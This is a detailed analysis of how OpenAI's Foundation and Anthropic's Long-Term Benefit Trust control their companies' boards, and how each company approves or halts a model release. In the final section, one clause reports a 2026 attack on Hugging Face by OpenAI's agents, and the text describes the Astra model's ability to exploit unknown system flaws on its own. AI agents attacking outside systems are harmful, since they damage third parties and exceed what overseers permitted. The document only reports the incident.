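According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate lets stockholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors by a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They might use this power against a director they thought too devoted to the mission.

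A vote to remove directors would be hard to win. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. With enough votes, they could dismiss three members of a nine-person board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

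Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate that states its mission;
- sell material assets, or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a contract term that usually covers mergers and sales of the whole company;
- issue more Class N shares;
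- create or issue other shares that carry a vote in electing directors, with exceptions for Class B shares, including those it issues to make acquisitions;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The list mostly protects the Foundation's own position. Without it, OpenAI Group's board could create a new class of voting shares and sell them to investors, leaving the Foundation with too few votes to decide anything. But the list does not cover the company's budget, choice of chief executive, military contracts or model launches. On those questions the Foundation must rely on the directors it has appointed, or on the SSC where safety is at stake.

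The Foundation can also give up the Class N shares, a decision that paragraph 2 leaves to its own board. Doing so would end the approval rights in paragraph 7. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to a charter amendment that materially reduces its Class N rights. The attorney general has no veto under the memorandum but would have time to go to court and argue that directors who gave up control for the company's convenience had broken their duty to the charity.

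### Would the Foundation use its power?

If the Foundation's board decided that OpenAI Group's directors were approving dangerous models too quickly, it could vote that same day to replace them all. Most of the people voting would be removing themselves, since nearly all of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board.

If the nonprofit did replace the company's directors, the new ones would immediately need to reassure investors, because OpenAI spends far more than it earns. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The same projections assume that revenue will triple in 2027, to $105 billion. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November 2026, about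 20% below its internal goal. Investors who cannot vote out the new directors could still refuse to buy more shares, and engineers could leave for a rival. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they reinstated him within five days.

A confrontation with OpenAI would also hurt the Foundation, because nearly all its wealth is in the company. A 1% fall in the value of its equity would cost it about $1.4 billion, more than 30 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025. Its directors could sincerely justify avoiding a confrontation on the grounds that it would take money from disease research.

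They would also need to know that something was wrong. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had not appointed its own chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. Still, the restructuring agreements made the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety, and one would expect its chair to mention that.

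The Foundation's power to replace the board can matter even if it is never used, because executives may consult the Foundation early and drop plans it would dislike. Outsiders would never hear about these cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that the company had not pushed back when his committee used its authority. His testimony is evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept a delay to a single model, but it is much weaker evidence that they and the company's investors would accept the removal of a whole board.

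Class N may be more useful for protecting the existing directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk. Companies often use such rights to keep their founders in control. The group argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, Class N mainly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. This helps safety somewhat, because no investor can install directors who promise faster launches, but it provides no way to correct the existing directors' own mistakes.

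A few changes would make the threat of replacement more believable. The Foundation could appoint more directors who serve only on its own board, and hire staff who can examine the company's safety decisions. It could also sell some of its shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, so that a fall in OpenAI's value would hurt it less. But the Foundation's ordinary shares also help it block votes to remove directors. If its stake fell to 10%, the other stockholders would need about 74% of the remaining votes to remove a director, instead of 90%.

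### What a stock-market listing would change

In August 2026, two months after OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). In December, the company was still planning for 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

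In a December memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main business measure, replacing the number of weekly users. Discounting counts a dollar expected next year as less than a dollar today, so delaying a launch lowers this measure even if every sale eventually happens. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), Brockman also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" and promised to keep safety and security in everything the company does. The memo doesn't change any director's legal duty, but managers judged on revenue will prepare many of the proposals that directors see.

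The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and the company cannot weaken them without the Foundation's consent. Nothing in the memorandum ends them when OpenAI lists. Investors have also shown they will buy shares on such terms. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a trust would keep electing most of the board after the listing, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported, and the offering still broke records.

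The rights should therefore survive by default, but OpenAI had not publicly confirmed this by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to. A listing would need the Foundation's approval only if it involved one of the six actions in paragraph 7, for example if OpenAI wanted to give public shareholders a vote in electing directors. Bankers might also press the Foundation to accept weaker rights in return for a higher price, and most of the directors deciding for the Foundation would be the same people trying to complete the sale.

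Even if Class N stays unchanged, selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If that stake fell to 20%, a vote to remove directors would need about 83% of the other stockholders' votes. The SSC's right to approve safety decisions needs separate confirmation because it comes from an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company rather than from the Class N shares.

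## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's seven co-founders started the company in 2021 and then designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to protect its mission, whereas the body overseeing OpenAI's mission is older than the company itself. The LTBT now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. A separate body, which belongs to the co-founders, holds a majority of the votes on nearly everything else that stockholders decide, including who fills the other three seats.

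The founders gained that majority through the stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, a day after trading began. The sale raised $93.5 billion rather than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks running it used their full option to buy extra shares. Accounts of the structure from September and October 2026 describe a proposal that is now in force.

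### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic planned for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for its 2021 funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to ask law professors and outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design. This led it to create a trust instead.

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as a dead client's children. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which its trustees manage to achieve a purpose, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company responsibly balances the interests of stockholders and the public. A trustee would find it hard to defend ignoring the stockholders altogether.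 The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a simpler job because they serve only a charitable mission.

A purpose trust also has no beneficiaries who could take careless trustees to court, so a good deal depends on the trustees themselves. There are five posts. Anthropic's board chose the first five people in 2023, after a year of searching and interviewing:

- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation;
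- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity;
- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board;
- Zach Robinson, who was the interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. A company that picks its own supervisors invites suspicion, but somebody had to choose the first group, and that choice matters less each time a trustee leaves, because trustees now choose their successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, explains that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The notice gives Anthropic's directors time to object, but they cannot veto an appointment, and stockholders have no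 vote on it.

The trustees have not always kept their own posts filled. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust took some time to replace them. One of the five posts was vacant again when Anthropic published its final prospectus in November 2026. Shah was still chair in October, according to KSL, which carried a Reuters report on the filing. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and later added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

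The trustees are distinguished, but their expertise is in health, law and economics. When Cuéllar joined, Shah praised his understanding of geopolitical competition and of how governments adopt AI. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A former central banker can presumably recognise capable directors, but the trustees also have to notice when a director they have chosen is handling a technical danger badly. To do that, they would need good advisers or a colleague who understands the research.

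### From one seat to four

The trust owns a single share, of a type called Class T. The share has no claim on profits, but it lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors.

Anthropic gradually increased the number of directors the trust could elect. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed the majority because it wanted the chance to correct an experimental structure, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects the public more and needs stronger checks.

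The board later grew to seven, so a majority now takes four seats. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer who went through the company's certificate of incorporation, lists who had elected each director by early October:

| Director in October 2026 | Who elected them | Who fills the seat since the listing |
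| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General stockholder vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders | General stockholder vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors holding preferred shares | General stockholder vote |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The LTBT | The LTBT |
| Chris Liddell | The LTBT | The LTBT |
| Vas Narasimhan | The LTBT | The LTBT |
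| Vacant | The LTBT | The LTBT |

The vacancy left the board with six people, so the trust's three directors were half of it rather than a majority. The certificate let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the trust's directors from the other three. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing and may have dropped the tie-break, but an empty seat would still leave the trust without a majority. Only the trustees can prevent this, by filling the seat promptly.

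One of the four seats may pose a similar problem even when it is full. Zinner notes that electing a director to it requires an additional approval. If someone outside the trust gives that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

Investors also lost influence over the board. Anthropic created Razavi's seat in 2023 so that investors would be "directly represented on the board into the future". Since the listing, the general vote has decided all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so investors can have a representative on the board only if the founders agree.

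### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit pointed out, because that decision belongs to the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority to run the company or set its strategy. They can give advice, which the directors and managers are free to ignore.

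Class T generally carries no vote on the other matters that go to stockholders, which at most companies include mergers. The trust does have a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. This is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's protection, because OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action. But notice is still useful because the trust can replace directors. If the trustees learned in March that the board planned to sell a large part of the company in June, they would have three months to elect directors who would vote against it.

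The trust also has no equivalent of the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. Anthropic has a safety committee, but it belongs to the board.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic described the same five classes of shares in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October and in its third amendment of 17 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
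| A | The public, founders, other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

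Anthropic's Class N shares deny their holders control, unlike OpenAI's unrelated shares of the same name, which carry it. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, together more than a quarter of the company, but neither could vote on any general matter. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at the restructuring was about as large as those two combined, and its votes could have decided an attempt to remove OpenAI's directors.

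A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake this way, the public would hold many more votes. The founders would still have 50.1% of the vote, because Class F's voting power is defined as a percentage, and the new votes would dilute only the other Class A holders.

### The founders' company

The Class F share belongs to a company called Founder LLC. Its members are Anthropic's seven founders: the two Amodeis, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. All seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since.

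According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who remains in the arrangement has one vote on how to use the founders' share of the general vote, and the majority decides. Four people can therefore control most of the general vote. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined holding at about 10% of the company, so those four would own perhaps 6%.

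The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei can't use the Class F share without persuading at least three of the others, including people who run research rather than the business. This is a check on one person's bad judgement, but a weaker one on mistakes the founders share. People who have worked together for a decade probably share quite a few assumptions.

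If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally counted in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders can decide the question. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split evenly over a merger. If 70% of Class A votes favour the merger, then 70% of Class F votes count in favour too, and the merger passes.

### After the founders leave

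Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the founders' majority would last only as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. The founders could therefore sell most of their stock, or lose four members of the group, and still control the general vote.

Once most founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will elect three directors. The trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. That slightly overstates the trust's power, since trustees still won't be able to give managers orders, but no single group of stockholders will have as much power as they do. The trust's lack of technical expertise will then matter more than it does today, when founders who know the subject are in charge.

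The board will also divide into three groups at that point, with each director serving three years, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement widely to fend off hostile takeovers. Anthropic hardly needs it while the trust controls four seats, because a hostile buyer could win at most three. If the trust had lost its powers, somebody who bought most of the Class A shares would still need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats, because the groups would have two, two and three directors.

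Anthropic has planned for that possibility too, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the company's rules would still bind directors to its public benefit provisions. The directors would then have only the ordinary balancing duty that applies at any public benefit corporation.

### If public shareholders oppose a costly delay

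Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a new model for three months because testers are not yet confident in its safeguards, and the delay costs $8 billion in profit. That is about 60 cents a share, based on roughly 13.4 billion shares, a count estimated from the company's share price and market value at the end of its first day of trading. Some large funds are angry, so they propose a resolution calling for an immediate launch and campaign against the directors.

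To keep the sums simple, suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares, which is probably a little high. Those 10 billion votes make up 49.9% of the total, so the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. The founders also own roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options as if they were shares. If every other Class A holder supports the resolution, the result is:

- for the resolution, 8.3 billion votes, or 41%;
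- against it, 11.7 billion votes, or 59%.

The funds lose even though every holder outside the founding group agrees with them. They also cannot replace the directors, because the founders' votes decide three seats and the trust fills the rest. Investors in the offering paid $93.5 billion for shares that carry less than 6% of the general vote.

Shareholders can still sell. A lower share price would hurt employees whose pay includes shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. But trading between investors takes no cash out of the company. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, on top of the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September. Its commitments for the following twelve months were about $70 billion, so it could probably operate with a low share price for a year or more. After that it would need outside money again,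 because its total commitments come to roughly $900 billion.

Shareholders without votes may then have more influence than those with them. Google and AMD have agreed to provide Anthropic with further financing on certain conditions, $10 billion from Google and up to $2.5 billion from AMD. Other suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner adds that having such rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to press the company.

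So the structure protects the judgement of the founders and the trust, whether they favour caution or speed. If Dario Amodei wants to keep his listing-day promise to take as long as safety requires, public shareholders can't outvote him. But a group of pension funds that thought Anthropic was moving too fast and asked for a three-month delay would also lose by 59% to 41%.

### If the trust wants new directors and the founders disagree

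Suppose the board has approved a launch by five votes to two, with the trust's four directors split evenly. The trustees think the decision was reckless and want to replace the two trust-elected directors who voted for it, but all seven founders object.

The founders' 50.1% has no effect here, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's seats. The trustees remove the two directors and elect two others. If the new directors join the two who opposed the launch, the trust's four directors can outvote the remaining three and stop the launch. The same four could dismiss Dario Amodei, so the trust could indirectly remove a chief executive.

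That result requires all four votes. If one of the new directors listened to the researchers and decided that the launch was safe, the vote would go four to three the other way. The trustees cannot instruct directors how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must make up their own minds. The trust could also fall one vote short if the approval attached to one seat let the founders' side block a replacement. The replacements and the vote would have to happen before the launch, since the trust cannot postpone the launch while it looks for candidates.

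According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. The September report described these votes as a tie-breaker, so employees may decide the outcome of a serious dispute between the founders and the trust.

It is hard to guess which side Anthropic's employees would take. Many own shares whose value depends on the next launch, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff helped force its directors to reinstate Sam Altman. But Anthropic has recruited people who care about safety, and some would know more about the model than the trustees do. A trustee would be wise to explain the decision to employees early. OpenAI's directors explained very little to their staff in 2023.

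### Who can change or end the trust's powers

The trust's critics worry more about who can take its powers away than about what it can do with them. Anthropic expected to make most changes to the trust by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also wrote what it called "failsafe" provisions, under which large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

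Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the emergency threshold as 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own share and nonvoting preferred shares. This figure applied until November 2025, but the site's automated check marks it as only partly right because it was one of two alternatives. The other required majorities of both the founders' stock and the preferred investors' stock. If simple majorities were enough, the founders and the larger investors could have overridden the trust with much less than 75% of all the votes.

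loops looked for the override in the certificate that was in force in October 2026 and did not find one. That certificate allowed the Class T share to be turned into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. loops infers that the means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

| Period | With the trustees' agreement | Without it |
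| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to November 2025 | The board or the other stockholders | 75% of the eligible voting power, or the alternative route through founders' and preferred stock |
| Shortly before the listing | Large majorities of several classes, to convert the Class T share | A supermajority of investors, under terms outside the certificate |
| Since the listing | The trust can still consent to changes | The founders together with the employees |

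The listing moved the emergency power from investors towards insiders. Everyone but the founders now has at most 49.9% of the general vote, so no supermajority is possible without the founders. Public shareholders therefore cannot end the trust this way on their own. The trust is safer from them than before but more exposed to the founders, who need only the employees' support to end it.

### Is the trust powerless?

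In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI developers do about safety, argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had published few details, and stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. The company had "not publicly demonstrated" that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic had answered part of this criticism a year earlier. It called the trust an experiment and said there had to be a way to repair it, because people rarely get such things right the first time. It also saw that somebody might use the repair process to escape the trust at a critical moment, so it made the required majorities rise as the trust gained power. This is a sensible reply to the complaint that an override exists at all, but it doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders can't tell whether an undisclosed threshold is high or low. They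 also had to take Anthropic's word for why the override would be used.

The critics were right that an override existed, and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus confirms that one still does, but their description of who holds it is out of date. They also wrote before the trust had a majority of the seats. The claim that it could do very little is now somewhat weaker, because the trust can, on paper, replace four of seven directors.

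Their central point still stands, though. The trust has elected the co-founder of Netflix, the head of a large drug company and a former White House official, all directors investors would be happy with. There is no public example of the trust choosing a director whom the founders or investors opposed, or removing one for being careless about safety. The trustees may have had no reason to, but outsiders can't tell whether they would dare to if they needed to.

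Anthropic could make the difference easier to see without taking any votes from the founders. It could publish the whole trust agreement and promise to announce immediately if anybody tried to use the override. It could also report each year how often the trustees met and what information they asked the company for.

### The case for an override

Some lawyers think the override makes the structure better. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a legal paper favoring Anthropic's model over OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, a power Fortune called a "kill switch". The argument is not that Anthropic has removed the conflict between mission and money.

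There is a good argument for having an override. Trustees who choose their own successors, have no money at stake and answer to no beneficiaries could become lazy or use the company for a cause of their own, and without an override nobody could remove them. Investors may also accept the trustees' power more readily if they know that truly bad trustees can be replaced. Otherwise they may look for another way to escape that power. Fortune quotes a warning that if OpenAI's structure spoils its stock-market listing, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Such a private negotiation could be worse for the mission than a fixed rule with a high threshold.

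A high threshold, however, works best in small disputes. If trustees and investors disagree about a director's qualifications, investors will struggle to collect 75% of the votes. But suppose the trust's directors stopped Anthropic's most valuable model, and the company lost a fifth of its $1.3 trillion market value. Stockholders would lose $260 billion, each in proportion to their shares, and all would have the same reason to vote for an override. Anthropic created the trust for extreme events, but in those events a very large majority of investors might agree to get rid of it.

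Since the listing, this argument has applied less directly, because investors no longer control the override. The founders may use it more carefully than investors would, since they have pledged most of their wealth to charity and understand AI far better than a typical fund manager. But the trust is supposed to be a check on the founders' own company. Their override can rescue the company from bad trustees, as an investor override can, but it doesn't help when the trustees are right and the founders are wrong. In that case, the trust's survival would depend on whether enough employees were willing to vote against the people who run the company and against their own likely financial interest as shareholders.

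## How a model release is approved or stopped

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they pick decides whether to release a model. Staff advise before the decision, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop the launch. At Anthropic, executives also decide, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot directly stop a launch.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's main rules for releasing a model are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. This version covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

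Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it could devise and carry out new forms of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker might be able to do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people often find better ways to use a model after its release. If the automated tests leave doubt, staff can turn to slower methods such as laboratory studies or trials with human experts.

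The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence. If the model has crossed one, staff must also write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones.

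The SAG only gives advice. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, may accept whatever risk remains, and can act without the SAG's participation. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same executives appoint the SAG's members for one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting to launches might not be reappointed. They also choose its chair, who settles any decision the group needs to make.

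The SAG's advice still has some influence, because an executive who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations.

The SSC comes last. Under the framework, it has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI wrote these rules when it had one main board. It now has two, and the framework doesn't specify which of them can reverse a decision.

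| Step at OpenAI | Who acts | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests | Technical staff | Report the results |
| Review of capabilities and safeguards | SAG | Advise |
| Launch decision | Chief executive or delegate | Decide, and accept the remaining risk |
| Safety oversight | SSC | Demand information, require changes, halt the release |
| Reversal | The board | Reverse the decision or order another course |

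### What the SSC can do

The committee's strongest powers come from the October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General. Paragraph 9 gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, in line with its practice before the restructuring. It also preserves the powers the nonprofit's board gave the committee in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, including oversight of how the company develops and deploys models.

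An approval right is stronger than a right to review, mainly because the launch can't go ahead until the committee has voted. Under a right to review, it goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. The word "effective" leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI has a formal vote on each model or a power to object that everyone treats as equivalent. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company should settle this.

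Paragraph 11 says more clearly that the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025. If testers found that a new model was extraordinarily good at persuading people to give away their savings, no threshold in the framework would block its release, but the SSC could. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to this authority.

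Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the board's regular papers and anything else the board gets about AI safety and security. This right doesn't cover information that managers haven't passed on to the board, so the SSC has to know enough to ask for it.

### A second rulebook

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

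| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| Models covered | Released models and some that only OpenAI uses | Mainly released models |
| At the highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Don't release the model while the remaining risk is too high |
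| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a launch warrants it and they are available | OpenAI may use them |
| Changes to the rules | The SAG recommends and executives decide | The legal department runs the process; the SSC receives material changes "for oversight" |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. It points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the newer document, and expresses doubt about the company's commitment to promises that appear only in the older one. The most important of these is the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold.

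The description "watered-down" is only partly fair. The newer framework covers much smaller disasters, and it adds risks, such as manipulation and loss of human control over a model, that the older one does not track as separate categories. The group also contrasts the two documents on outside testing, but they differ little there, because the older one promised such testing only when OpenAI thought a launch needed it. The complaint about halting development is much stronger, because a company that intends to keep a promise to halt has little reason to leave it out of the document that a state can enforce.

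The new framework doesn't change who approves a launch, since it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details. It does add another board, the directors of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee these risks for European purposes but have no express power under the framework to stop a release.

### Anthropic's procedure

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company follows the policy, decide whether a model can be released. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, they decided after staff had tested the model for dangerous capabilities and written up the results and the planned safeguards. They also informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. The board had to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy itself.

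Anthropic gave its directors a formal vote on the rules, which OpenAI's framework does not do. They also had a right to be told about a particular launch, but their only other power over it was the general authority that any board has over its chief executive.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. As Transformer reported that month, Anthropic dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

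A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the world may get the same dangerous capability a few weeks later from a company with worse safeguards. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for three months and stay ahead, but one that is only a month ahead would fall behind.

But the new policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would also have to estimate its lead even though its rivals keep their best models secret. An executive who wanted to continue could probably make a reasonable argument that the lead was too small to require a pause.

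OpenAI also has an exception for competition, but a narrower one. It may lower its safeguards after confirming that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, whereas Anthropic's exception can apply before anyone has released such a model. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The weakness of this last condition is that it becomes easier to meet each time the other developer's safeguards get worse.

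In place of the old pledge, version 3.0 relies heavily on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for improving safeguards, and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. The policy also provides for outside review. Executives still decide whether to release a model, but the reports and reviewers give directors information beyond a manager's summary and can embarrass executives who take a bad risk.

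KSL's report on the October 2026 filing described no power for the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board to stop a release. The committee could take a concern to the full board, which could order the chief executive to wait. If the board refused, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could only replace directors, which is slow. Anthropic's procedure therefore depends on its executives and directors agreeing to be careful, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release on its own.

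### Two formal delays

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes a transcript in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models.

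The testimony shows that the committee looks at models before release and that managers have waited for it, which is more than most people knew about any AI developer's board. The informal delays may be more informative than the formal ones, because a committee that can delay a launch by requesting another test seldom needs to forbid one, and managers who expect the request will run the test beforehand.

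The public doesn't know which two models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee or whether OpenAI changed anything before the launches. Two delays could mean close supervision if the committee reviewed ten models, but rather loose supervision if it reviewed a hundred. "Requested" is also a mild word, since the committee can give orders. The lack of pushback he described might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it had not yet asked for anything they strongly opposed.

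### The Astra decisions

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI restricted a very capable model, then released it, and then withheld its successor. This was the hardest public test of the procedure so far, and the executives' role in it is much easier to see than the board's.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited Astra's early results and that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also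 paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with stronger safeguards.

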